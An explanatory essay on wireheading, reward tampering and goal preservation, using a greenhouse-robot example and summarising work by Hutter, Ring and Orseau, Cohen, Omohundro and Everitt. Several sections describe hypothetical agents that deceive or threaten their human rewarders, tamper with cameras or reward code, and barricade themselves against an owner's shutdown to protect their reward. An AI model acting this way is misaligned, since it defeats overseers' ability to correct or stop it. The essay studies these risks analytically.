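# Can an agent refuse rewards that conflict with its longer-term goals?

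## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, or certain computer programs. An agent may come across an option that yields more pleasure or reward than any other but would end its pursuit of its current goal. Addictive drugs are the familiar human example. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises for machines that learn from a reward signal and might find a way to set that signal themselves. In both cases, the question is whether the agent can think the option through in advance and turn it down, and what about the agent would make it do so reliably.

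In an invented example, a robot tends a greenhouse. Each day of tending yields 0.6 units of healthy plants and earns the robot 0.6 units of reward. If the robot presses a button, it will receive 1 unit of reward a day forever but never tend the plants again. Can the robot foresee this, judge it by its concern for the plants, and decline to press the button?

It matters that pressing the button ends the tending, because a robot that could press it and keep watering would get full reward and healthy plants, and would have nothing to refuse. It also matters that the button really gives the reward. A robot that holds back because it suspects a trick is acting sensibly, but it hasn't shown that it can refuse a reward.

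### Reward, utility and time

Reward, in the technical sense, is a number that an agent receives after acting and that a learning algorithm uses to change the agent's behaviour. It is not the same as felt pleasure. A very simple program can receive a reward of 0.6, and we need not assume that it enjoys anything. Pleasure seems to shape people's behaviour in some of the same ways, which is why the drug and the button look so alike, but an argument about pleasure doesn't automatically apply to reward, or vice versa.

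A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far, such as "water any bed that looks dry, otherwise prune." A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, or whole histories, by how well they satisfy the agent's goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard mathematical version, in which the utility function assigns the history so far a score between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper treats the reward-seeking agent as a special case whose utility at each step equals the last reward it received.

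The robot could have a utility function that counts healthy plants or one that counts reward. On an ordinary day, both give 0.6. Someone could watch the robot work for years without learning which one it has, because the two functions give different values only when the robot reaches the button.

The payoffs arrive over many days, so the robot needs some way to compare a stream of them with another stream. The usual device is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a payoff once for each step it lies in the future. The robot's discount factor is 0.9. A reward of 1 counts as 1 today, 0.9 if it comes tomorrow, and 0.81 if it comes the day after. The button's reward is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on without end. Call the total G. Everything after the first term is the same series put off by a day, so it is worth 0.9 × G, which means that G = 1 + 0.9G. Hence

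G = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Tending the plants forever brings 0.6 a day, so it is worth 6 in reward and 6 in plants. Pressing the button is worth 10 in reward and nothing in plants.

A value function estimates how much reward or utility will follow from a situation or an action. The value of an action can be calculated as what it brings now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. For a robot that tends plants today and will keep tending them, that is 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6. An agent that plans well compares these values rather than what each action brings today, so its choices depend heavily on whether its value function adds up reward or plants.

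### Learning from reward, and planning

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by rewarding it. After each reward, the algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions followed by better-than-usual reward become more likely. Suppose a gardening robot is equally likely to water in the morning or at noon, and its average reward so far is 0.4. It waters in the morning and receives 0.6. Under one simple textbook rule, with a step size of 1, its chance of watering in the morning next time rises from 50% to about 55%. After many thousands of these adjustments, the robot becomes a good gardener. The adjustments don't require it to know that reward exists, let alone to want it.

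An agent that learns only in this way repeats what has worked. An agent that plans has a model of the world, a stored account of what leads to what, and uses it to work out the results of actions it has never tried. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the difference with a bear that does a trick to get a fish. A simple learner may just connect the trick with the fish, while a smarter one that understands the world well may see other ways to get the fish.

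Psychologists have a test for telling the two apart in animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected one group with a nausea-inducing poison until those rats would no longer touch the pellets. When the lever came back, now disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though sickness had never followed a press. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets make them ill. This is the common reading, though not every psychologist accepts it. Adams ran a similar experiment the next year and found that the amount of training mattered. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as vigorously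 as before.

The robot has to plan before pressing the greenhouse button because it can press it only once. Trial and error would teach it what the button does, but too late for it to go back. To refuse for a reason, it has to foresee the result. The overtrained rats suggest that an agent may be able to foresee a bad result and still act from habit.

### Three different offers

People who discuss this problem often run together three offers that put quite different demands on an agent.

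The simplest case is an ordinary tempting reward. Suppose the greenhouse owner starts giving the robot a reward of 1 a day for sweeping the yard. The reward comes through the normal channel for the thing the owner chose to reward, and the robot's goals don't change, but the plants die. Sometimes a reward of this sort exists only because the designer made a mistake. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, mention a program meant to win a boat race, which learned to circle one spot collecting stray points and never reached the finishing line. The scoring worked as written. The boat is an example of reward hacking, the wider class of cases in which an agent scores well on its reward while failing at the intended task.

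A second sort of offer would change the agent's own goals. Here the button rewrites the robot's utility function, so that from tomorrow an idle day counts as a perfect one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a chess program that submits its moves as text. The program discovers that, because of a bug, entering a certain line of text instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Once it enters that line, it has no reason to play chess. This sort of offer is peculiar because the agent won't regret accepting it. With its new goals, the robot would look at the dead plants and find nothing wrong, so it could only object before pressing the button.

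The remaining offer is reward tampering, which means interfering with the signal that reports success. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides it into two kinds. The agent can alter the reward function, the software that turns information about the world into a number, or it can corrupt the information going in. The robot might edit the program that scores plant health, or it might tape a photograph of a thriving tomato plant over its camera. In the plain version of the greenhouse case, the button tampers with the reward function, because it keeps the number at 1 whatever happens to the plants. If the robot cares about the plants, it could still care about them after pressing the button. It would then receive full reward forever while things went badly by its own standards.

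Wireheading means getting reward or pleasure by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it, instead of doing what the mechanism was meant to reward. The word comes from science fiction, where Larry Niven used it in 1969 for people with a wire to the brain's pleasure centre. Majha and colleagues trace the idea to electrode experiments on rodents in 1954. Definitions vary. A long essay on the website Reducing Suffering uses the word for any faking of one's own reward signals, including by taking drugs. Majha and colleagues also include an agent that edits its own beliefs, if its reward depends on them. For example, a cleaning robot might write "the room is clean" into its memory.

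*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking but gives it a different remedy. The designer can correct the boat that circles for points by writing a better reward. This doesn't help if an agent can control its own reward signal, because it can overwrite the new reward too, so the designer has to keep the signal out of the agent's control.

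### Patience is not enough

The greenhouse robot needs something different from the familiar skill of turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, though the two can look alike.

A different button gives 3 units of reward once and nothing afterwards, and it also ends the tending. A robot that cares only about reward should leave this button alone, because tending is worth 6. A less patient robot, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, should press it, because tending would then be worth only 0.6/(1 − 0.5), or 1.2.

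The original button gives a reward of 1 a day, today and on every later day, while tending gives 0.6. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 100 for the button and 60 for tending. No discount factor reverses the order, because the button gives more reward every day. A robot that refuses this button by its own calculation must be giving weight to something besides reward.

The essay at Reducing Suffering expresses this with utility functions. A far-sighted egoist's utility is the discounted sum of its own future rewards. A parent's might be its own happiness plus half the happiness of each child, though these weights are only illustrative. A parent maximizing this sum would refuse something very pleasant if it reduced the children's weighted happiness by more than it raised the parent's own. Refusing the largest reward becomes possible once an agent's utility includes a term for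 something other than its own reward.

Decision theory has a more general pair of terms for the same idea. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is the worth something has to an agent only because of what it leads to. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man who pockets his car keys to drive to a shop for chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. The keys had instrumental value to him only while they could help him get chocolate.

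A robot that wants healthy plants for their own sake values water only as a means, like the keys, and it might value reward the same way. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes agents that use reward as evidence about what their utility function should be. For such an agent, a reward of 0.6 is useful information about how it is doing, while a meter stuck at 1 provides none. A robot that wants reward for its own sake values the plants only as a means, and it no longer needs them now that the button provides the reward.

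### Four answers

Some of the disagreement about whether the robot can refuse comes from people having different robots in mind. There are four main views:

- A reward maximiser cannot refuse, because the button offers more of the only thing it wants; in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for such an agent.
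- An agent that judges plans by the goals it has now, including plans that would change those goals, will refuse, provided that it also foresees how the change would affect what it does later.
- A trained agent will refuse rewards that it has not learned to want, since on the account in *Reward is not the optimization target* reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training and does not thereby become the thing the agent is after.
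- A hedonist thinks that refusal is a mistake wherever the button brings real felt pleasure, because pleasure is the only thing good in itself and the agent would be choosing less of it.

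## The view that an agent which wants only reward cannot refuse it

Suppose the greenhouse robot cares about reward and nothing else. Pressing the button is worth 10 to it and tending the plants is worth 6, so it presses the button. It may understand that the plants will die, and that the owner gave it reward only to get healthy plants. The robot uses facts like these to predict its reward, but they don't change either value.

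More intelligence doesn't help such an agent refuse reward. A less intelligent robot might tend the plants for years because it hasn't noticed the button or can't work out what it does. A more intelligent robot will find the button sooner, and might build one if there is none. If this view is right, simple reward-seeking machines behave well partly because they are ignorant, and we shouldn't expect their good behavior to last as they improve.

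"Cannot refuse" means that the robot has thought the choice through and found no reason to refuse, not that it gives in to temptation. By its own standards, refusing would be a mistake that would lose it 4 units of reward.

### An ideal reward maximiser

The best-known model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives AIXI the goal of maximizing the reward it receives, whatever environment it is in. Nobody could run AIXI, because its calculations would take unlimited computing power, but we can still use it to ask what a reward maximizer would do if it never reasoned badly.

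AIXI doesn't know at the start what sort of world it is in. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, and it discards the ones that conflict with its experience so far. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so AIXI takes short explanations more seriously than long ones. It then gives each policy p a score:

V(p) = the sum, over every remaining program q, of 2^(−length of q) × R(p, q)

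Here R(p, q) is the total future reward that the policy p would collect if q were the true description of the world. AIXI takes its next action from the policy with the highest score.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the robot has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12 (real ones would be far longer). The button works in the shorter program, but in the longer one it gives no reward and still ends the tending. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the robot is 80% confident in it, and pressing is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Tending is worth 6 in either program, so the robot presses the button.

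Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* describes AIXI's reward as bars on a screen, which AIXI wants to be as high as possible and doesn't connect to any pattern in the world. If a man called Bob gives the reward by pushing a button, AIXI may find that it can threaten or deceive him, or get someone else to take his place.

In his 2003 paper, Hutter also warned that intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten their human teachers, and that AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. But he thought AIXI would "probably resist" hacking because it was unlikely to help AIXI survive in the long term, and he compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

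This sort of resistance is possible only if the hack yields less reward than resisting it. Imagine that the greenhouse button gives the robot a reward of 1 a day until it burns the robot out. Eight days of this are worth about 5.7 and nine days about 6.1, so the robot should refuse the button if burnout takes eight days and press it if burnout takes nine. If the button is safe, Hutter's reason for resisting no longer applies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was less optimistic. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

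### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a more general argument. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment, so that everything the agent observes passes through it. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program for altering the next observation. The box initially passes observations along unchanged, and the agent can leave it that way or have it report whatever the agent chooses.

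Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same general way as AIXI but have different goals. The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.

They also worked out how sure the agent has to be that the box exists. Call that probability P, and let r be the average reward that the agent expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously supposes that honest work would earn full reward in a world without a box. Using the box comes out ahead once

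P > 1/(2 − r).

For an agent that earns 0.6 honestly, like the greenhouse robot, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. It rises as honest work earns more reward, and an agent that already got full reward would have nothing to gain.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the one time it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. It doesn't want reward, but Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of what it observes, so it can have the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the honest route takes ten steps and the fake takes three, then under their formula the agent uses the box even if it is only 1% sure that the box exists.

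The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It uses the box to feed itself something easy to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. Its goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it can learn little about which world it is in from an observation it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems, and the one about the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows its true environment. The result for the reinforcement-learning agent is the most secure of the four, but it's close to a restatement of what the agent wants. The result for the goal-seeker is more surprising, because it suggests that removing reward from an agent's goal isn't enough if the agent can still satisfy the new goal by changing what it sees.

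They also compare the box with drugs, but find the comparison imperfect. A person on drugs may lose the ability to think clearly, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent only has to fake the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else and remain capable.

### Would an agent look for the box?

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had already explored enough to learn about the box. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would find something like the box by experiment. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

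Cohen starts with a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as reward. Since the number is correct, we can't blame any bad behavior on a badly written reward function, which is the usual explanation.

As far as the agent knows, its reward might depend on the number the box displays or on the number the camera sees. So far these have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which one matters. But it can show the camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it. When its reward goes to 1, the agent learns that the reward depends on the number the camera sees, and from then on its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

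The argument needs six assumptions, which in Cohen's account are roughly these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it will test a hypothesis if the answer is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation that its designers would prefer, here the number on the box.
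4. Testing is cheap compared with what the agent might gain.
5. The agent has enough freedom of action that some plan for taking lasting control of its reward, against human opposition, would work.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks, and a more patient agent is much readier to tamper. Suppose the greenhouse robot can tape a photograph of a healthy plant over its camera for a day, and take it down again if this doesn't work. If it works, the robot gets 1 a day from then on, worth 10. If it fails, the robot loses a day's reward and goes back to tending, which leaves it with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Trying the photograph beats plain tending once the robot thinks it has about a 13% chance of working. With a discount factor of 0.99, a chance of about 1.5% is enough. A robot that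 cares only about today's reward needs 60%.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" would probably be a far simpler theory than any about a computer on Earth that scores its games, so the third assumption would fail. Cohen has also designed an agent for which the second fails, though this took deliberate effort. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines the opposite extreme, a language model that sets its own reward by grading its own answers. Such a model hardly needs to search for a way to control its reward.

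### The Lebowski theorem

Some people find this reassuring, because a very intelligent machine that can give itself full reward might do that and leave us alone.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach put the idea in a tweet, which *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes as tongue-in-cheek. Bach's "theorem" is that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function." It is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI so devoted to making paperclips that it turned the Earth into paperclip factories. The joke appeared earlier in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where a clever enough machine considers whether to do its task or find a way out of it, and picks whichever is easier.

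The theorem is nearly right about agents whose goal is the reward signal, because once a hack can hold the signal at its maximum, no honest task can yield more. But "harder" is the wrong word, since AIXI avoids effort only where it would reduce its reward. It would do an enormous amount of work if that brought slightly more reward in total than the hack.

For an agent that wants anything besides reward, the theorem assumes what it needs to prove. An AI that wants paperclips gets none by hacking its reward function, so it doesn't matter how easy the hack is. Buying a photograph taken from the summit of Everest is much easier than climbing it, but we don't expect every mountaineer to settle for the photograph. To predict that the paperclip AI will hack its reward, we have to suppose that it wanted reward all along and made paperclips only to get it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues did prove a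 similar theorem, but it concerns agents that evaluate the future by whatever goals they will have by then.

### What the robot would do for the button

The picture of the idle machine is also misleading about agents that do want reward. The greenhouse robot can work hard and give up reward now for more later. Suppose the button is behind a locked door and the robot earns nothing while it breaks in. The robot would work on the door for up to four days, because 10 units of reward put off by four days are still worth about 6.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would work for up to 50 days.

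The robot also has to keep receiving the reward after it presses the button. Suppose that each day after the press, there is a 10% chance that the owner notices and switches it off for good. Pressing is then worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, so the robot goes on tending the plants and looks just like a robot that has refused. But if it can spend one day without reward barricading the greenhouse, and this cuts the daily risk to 1%, then barricading and pressing are together worth about 8.3. So the robot will behave well only until it can protect itself from the owner.

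Ring and Orseau reach a similar result in the second half of their paper, where they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simple case, the agent either stays intact and collects full reward from its delusion box, or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. Staying intact therefore maximizes reward, so the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

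Cohen goes much further, arguing that some small risk to the reward always remains and that an agent that cares only about reward will keep spending energy to reduce that risk, including energy that people need to grow food. When an interviewer suggested that the agent could just seal itself in and hold pieces of paper up to the camera, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced version of such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

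That conclusion requires the fifth and sixth assumptions and an agent that looks very far ahead. The greenhouse robot has a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward 50 days away counts for about half a percent as much as the same reward today, and the robot has almost no reason to prepare for comets. It does have a reason to bar the door, which doesn't require anything like a plan to take over the world.

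### Whether the agent wants reward

AIXI wants only reward, because Hutter wrote the sum of rewards into the rule by which it chooses actions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. This is one of their reasons for extending the model to agents with other utility functions. They also point out that today's leading AI systems are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

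The usual objection to applying Cohen's argument to trained agents is that training with reward doesn't make an agent want reward. A program that has learned to win at chess may just want to win at chess. Cohen thinks this is partly a dispute about words. In Cohen's terms, such a program is completely convinced that reward comes from winning, so the critics are in effect denying the third assumption.

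Cohen replies first that an agent dropped into a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it could then interfere with that observation. This seems right for agents that must keep learning their goals, but a robot that already knows how to tend plants may not be one of them. Cohen's second reply is that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to. This is harder to judge, because an agent that wants reward and one that wants to do the job well can earn the same amount in ordinary training. To conclude from the comparison of 10 with 6 that the greenhouse robot will press the button, we also have to assume that an agent built or trained with reward has reward as its goal.

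## The view that an agent which judges by its present goals will refuse

If the greenhouse robot's utility function counts healthy plants, tending scores 6 and pressing the button scores 0, so the robot goes on tending. It may know exactly how much reward it is giving up, but its utility function doesn't count reward.

If the robot pressed the button that rewrites its utility function, every day would score 1, so it would have nothing left to work for and would sit idle. This outcome would score 10 under the new function and 0 under the present one. The robot has to use one of the two functions to decide whether to press the button, and people who think it can refuse say it should use its present one. In this approach, called present-goal evaluation, the agent judges every plan by its current goals, including plans that would replace those goals.

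*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this an "elegant solution" to wireheading and describes how an agent would do it. The agent uses its model of the world to simulate the probable results of each policy, then scores those futures with its current reward function, even the ones in which it would have a different reward function. So the robot can correctly predict that it would later rate its idle days as perfect, and still give them a 0 now.

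### Why an agent would protect its goals

Yudkowsky gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone now, and he knows that wanting to would make him more likely to do it, so he refuses the pill if he correctly predicts its effect. Yampolskiy quotes this example in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, along with the general claim Yudkowsky draws from it, a "folk theorem" that rational agents will ordinarily modify themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences about outcomes.

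The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar claim about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend, among other things, to preserve their utility functions unless somebody deliberately counteracted this tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a random fault or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it used to want. The agent has a reason to guard its goals even if it doesn't value them for their own sake, as long as it values books and sees that there will be more of them if it goes on valuing them.

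The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. A robot that stops caring about the hose once the greenhouse has sprinklers still has the same final goal.

An agent's final goals can also sometimes favour changing those same goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it. It might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a very poor system might accept payment for modifying its goals to promote a marketer's products, since with no resources it would achieve little anyway. Suppose the greenhouse robot's owner promises to bring in a better machine that produces 0.7 units of healthy plants a day, but only if the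 robot presses the button. Pressing is then worth 7 in plants, so the robot should press. An agent that judges by its present goals therefore refuses only those changes to its goals that lose more than they gain by its current standards.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built the idea into a theoretical design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program has two parts at the start. One deals with the world, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a proof that

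utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code.

When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite.

The right-hand side includes whatever the machine would gain by continuing to search. Suppose one rewrite is worth 6.2 and leaving the code alone is worth 6.5, because a better rewrite is likely to turn up soon. The machine can't prove the inequality for that rewrite, so it waits. The left-hand side includes the effects of every later rewrite that this one makes possible, so the machine can't accept a harmless-looking change that it knows will lead to a ruinous one.

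The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. A function that scores every day as 1 would normally fail this test for a machine whose goal is to have plants. The machine refuses changes by default, so it leaves its code alone when it can't work out what a change would do. It therefore also rejects useful changes that it can't prove useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there will always be some true statements it can't prove. The proofs also depend on the machine's axioms, and if these misdescribe the hardware, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is safe.

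In Schmidhuber's own example, the utility function adds up expected future reward. He notes that in some environments the best way to get reward is to become dumb, by repeating a single action that activates a pleasure centre, as quickly as possible and forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and still be judging correctly by its present goal. Present-goal evaluation protects whatever goal the agent has, and an agent whose goal is reward will use it to find the best way to get reward.

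### Before the act or after it

Brian Tomasik, in an essay at Reducing Suffering, suggests that whether an agent wireheads may depend on when it evaluates an action. If it scores the action with the utility function it will have afterwards, it can choose an action that rewrites that function to give the action the highest possible score. This is harder if it uses the function it has beforehand.

Tomasik imagines both agents considering a rewrite of the code that reports their reward. One reasons that its goal is to maximize reported reward, and faking the report is the fastest and surest way to do that. The other reasons that after the rewrite it would stop trying to change the outside world, which would be very bad by its current standards, so it decides not to make the rewrite and to take care not to do so by accident.

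In this illustration, though, both agents evaluate the rewrite beforehand, and one fakes its reward because its present goal is reported reward. So the content of the goal matters, not only the timing of the evaluation. Omohundro makes this point with a chess machine that counts its wins in a memory register. If its utility function is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing. If the function is about winning games, and the machine represents "winning" correctly, it will recognize that a version of itself that just increases the number would not win more games. How to give a machine a goal about games instead of its own records is a separate problem.

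Tomasik says he is unsure about the conclusion, and mentions having heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves. Yampolskiy describes one, a program called Eurisko that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own goals and rules of thumb to make discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement to value making no errors as highly as making new discoveries, so it could meet its goal by doing nothing.

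### Three ways to value a change to oneself

Omohundro didn't specify exactly what kind of agent his argument requires. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three natural agent designs.

In their model, the agent acts on the world at each step and also picks the utility function it will have at the next step. If it picks the one it already has, it stays the same. In another version, it picks its next policy directly. The model greatly exaggerates how easily a real agent could change itself, but the exaggeration is deliberate. If an agent that can make any change at any time won't make a harmful one, we needn't worry about a similar agent with fewer opportunities.

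The three designs differ in whether the agent scores the future with its present utility function or the one it will have by then, and in whether it expects its later actions to be chosen by its present policy or the one that the change would install.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The name has nothing to do with felt pleasure.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it forecasts as though its present policy will stay in charge whatever it does to itself.
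- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function, and it forecasts that the newly installed policy will be in charge.

Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the action the agent is considering, and h′ the history one step later, after the agent has acted and seen the result. In slightly simplified notation, the values of the action are:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ × V(h′, π_now)]

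Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ × V(h′, π_now)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ × V(h′, π_next)]

Q is the value of taking action a after history h. E is an average over what the agent might see next, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. The discount factor γ is 0.9 for the greenhouse robot. The present utility function is u_now, and u_next is the one that the action installs. Similarly, π_now is the present policy, and π_next is the one in charge after the action. V(h′, π) is the value of continuing from h′ with policy π choosing the actions. The agent calculates it by applying the same equation again, one step later. At every step, u_now remains the function the agent has today, while u_next becomes whichever function is in force by then.

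In this model the robot can press the goal-changing button without losing the day's work, so it still produces 0.6 units of healthy plants today. After that it sits idle. The three designs value the choice like this:

| Agent | Value of pressing | Value of never pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Presses |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 6 | Refuses |

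### The three theorems

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a general result about each design. For the hedonistic agent, by Theorem 14, no policy has a higher value than one that always installs a utility function equal to 1 everywhere. Utilities never exceed 1, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), the value of getting 1 at every step. A policy that always installs the constant function gets exactly this value. The theorem still holds if the agent correctly forecasts its future policy, so it will make the change even if it knows that it will never do useful work again.

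By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the change they make to the agent at one point. Its forecast uses the present policy, so the newly installed policy never appears in the calculation, and the change doesn't affect any other term. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a bad change. The paper counts accidents as changes of this sort. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has in effect installed a worse policy, and an ignorant rover doesn't take this into account when it chooses its route.

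Theorem 16 is the one that supports refusal. Suppose the agent's first policy is the best possible one by the realistic equation. Then at every later step, whatever it has seen and whatever changes it has made to itself, its next action is as good by its original utility function as the action its first policy would have taken. In symbols, with π_1 the first policy, π_t the one in charge at step t, and Q_1 the realistic value according to the original utility function,

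Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h)).

The proof starts from the assumption that the first policy chooses the best action. Suppose the agent has acted as well as possible up to some point and could install a policy that would do worse after some observation. Every observation has a nonzero probability in the model, so installing the worse policy would lower the expected value, and an agent that always chooses the best action won't install it. Whatever policy it does install must therefore also choose the best action at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

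The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, for example by making its code faster. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had shown that at least one best policy never modifies itself. But ignorant agents also have such a policy, and they may have other, equally good policies that ruin them. Theorem 16 rules this out for realistic agents, because it covers every best policy.

The chess program that can set its own utility to 1 with a text command shows how the designs differ. Its utility at each step is its reward, which depends on whether its move was legal and who has won. Suppose it averages 0.5 per step by playing properly, which is worth 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that after the change it would enter random text and earn no reward. A hedonistic program values the change at 10 and makes it. An ignorant program expects to keep playing just as well after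 the change, so it values both options at 5 if the command doesn't use up a move. A realistic program predicts that it would stop winning, so it values the change at almost nothing and keeps playing chess.

The realistic chess program's only goal is reward, and it refuses to change that goal because it would then get less reward. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will play honestly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out in a footnote that the program might still tamper with the chessboard software to receive high reward without winning. This would change only the information the program receives, not its utility function. Likewise, a reward-maximizing greenhouse robot would refuse to press a button that made it stop caring about reward, but it would press the button that sends it a reward of 1 a day.

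### How much the theorem assumes

Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents score well on their original utility function, because the realistic equation calculates that score. The theorem is useful mainly for showing what else must be true.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows what a change would do to it. Yampolskiy thinks the whole argument fails because of this assumption. In real life, Gandhi would find a pill without knowing what was in it, and could never predict its effects perfectly. Yampolskiy imagines a machine that correctly analyses 99% of proposed changes to its reward function. One decision in a hundred would then be wrong, and since a superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions a second, it would go wrong as soon as it was turned on.

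The arithmetic overstates the danger, because very few of those decisions would be about rewriting the machine's own goals, and a machine that knows its error rate can take it into account. But some danger remains. Suppose an upgrade would raise the greenhouse robot's output from 0.6 to 0.63 a day, with some chance of ruining it completely. The upgrade is worth 6.3 if it works, so the robot should accept it as long as the chance of ruin is below about 4.8%. If the chance is 1% each time, a robot that accepts ten such upgrades has nearly a 10% chance of ruining itself. Present-goal evaluation makes an agent refuse changes that it expects to be bad, but not every change that might turn out badly.

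The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on which changes it has made to itself in the past. For example, what it sees next depends on its actions in the world, not on its changes to its own code. The assumption fails if people can inspect the agent's goals and treat it differently as a result, as in Bostrom's example of the agent that nobody trusts. It would also fail for an agent that disliked self-modification in itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues deliberately left out any such dislike to show that an agent can avoid harmful changes without it.

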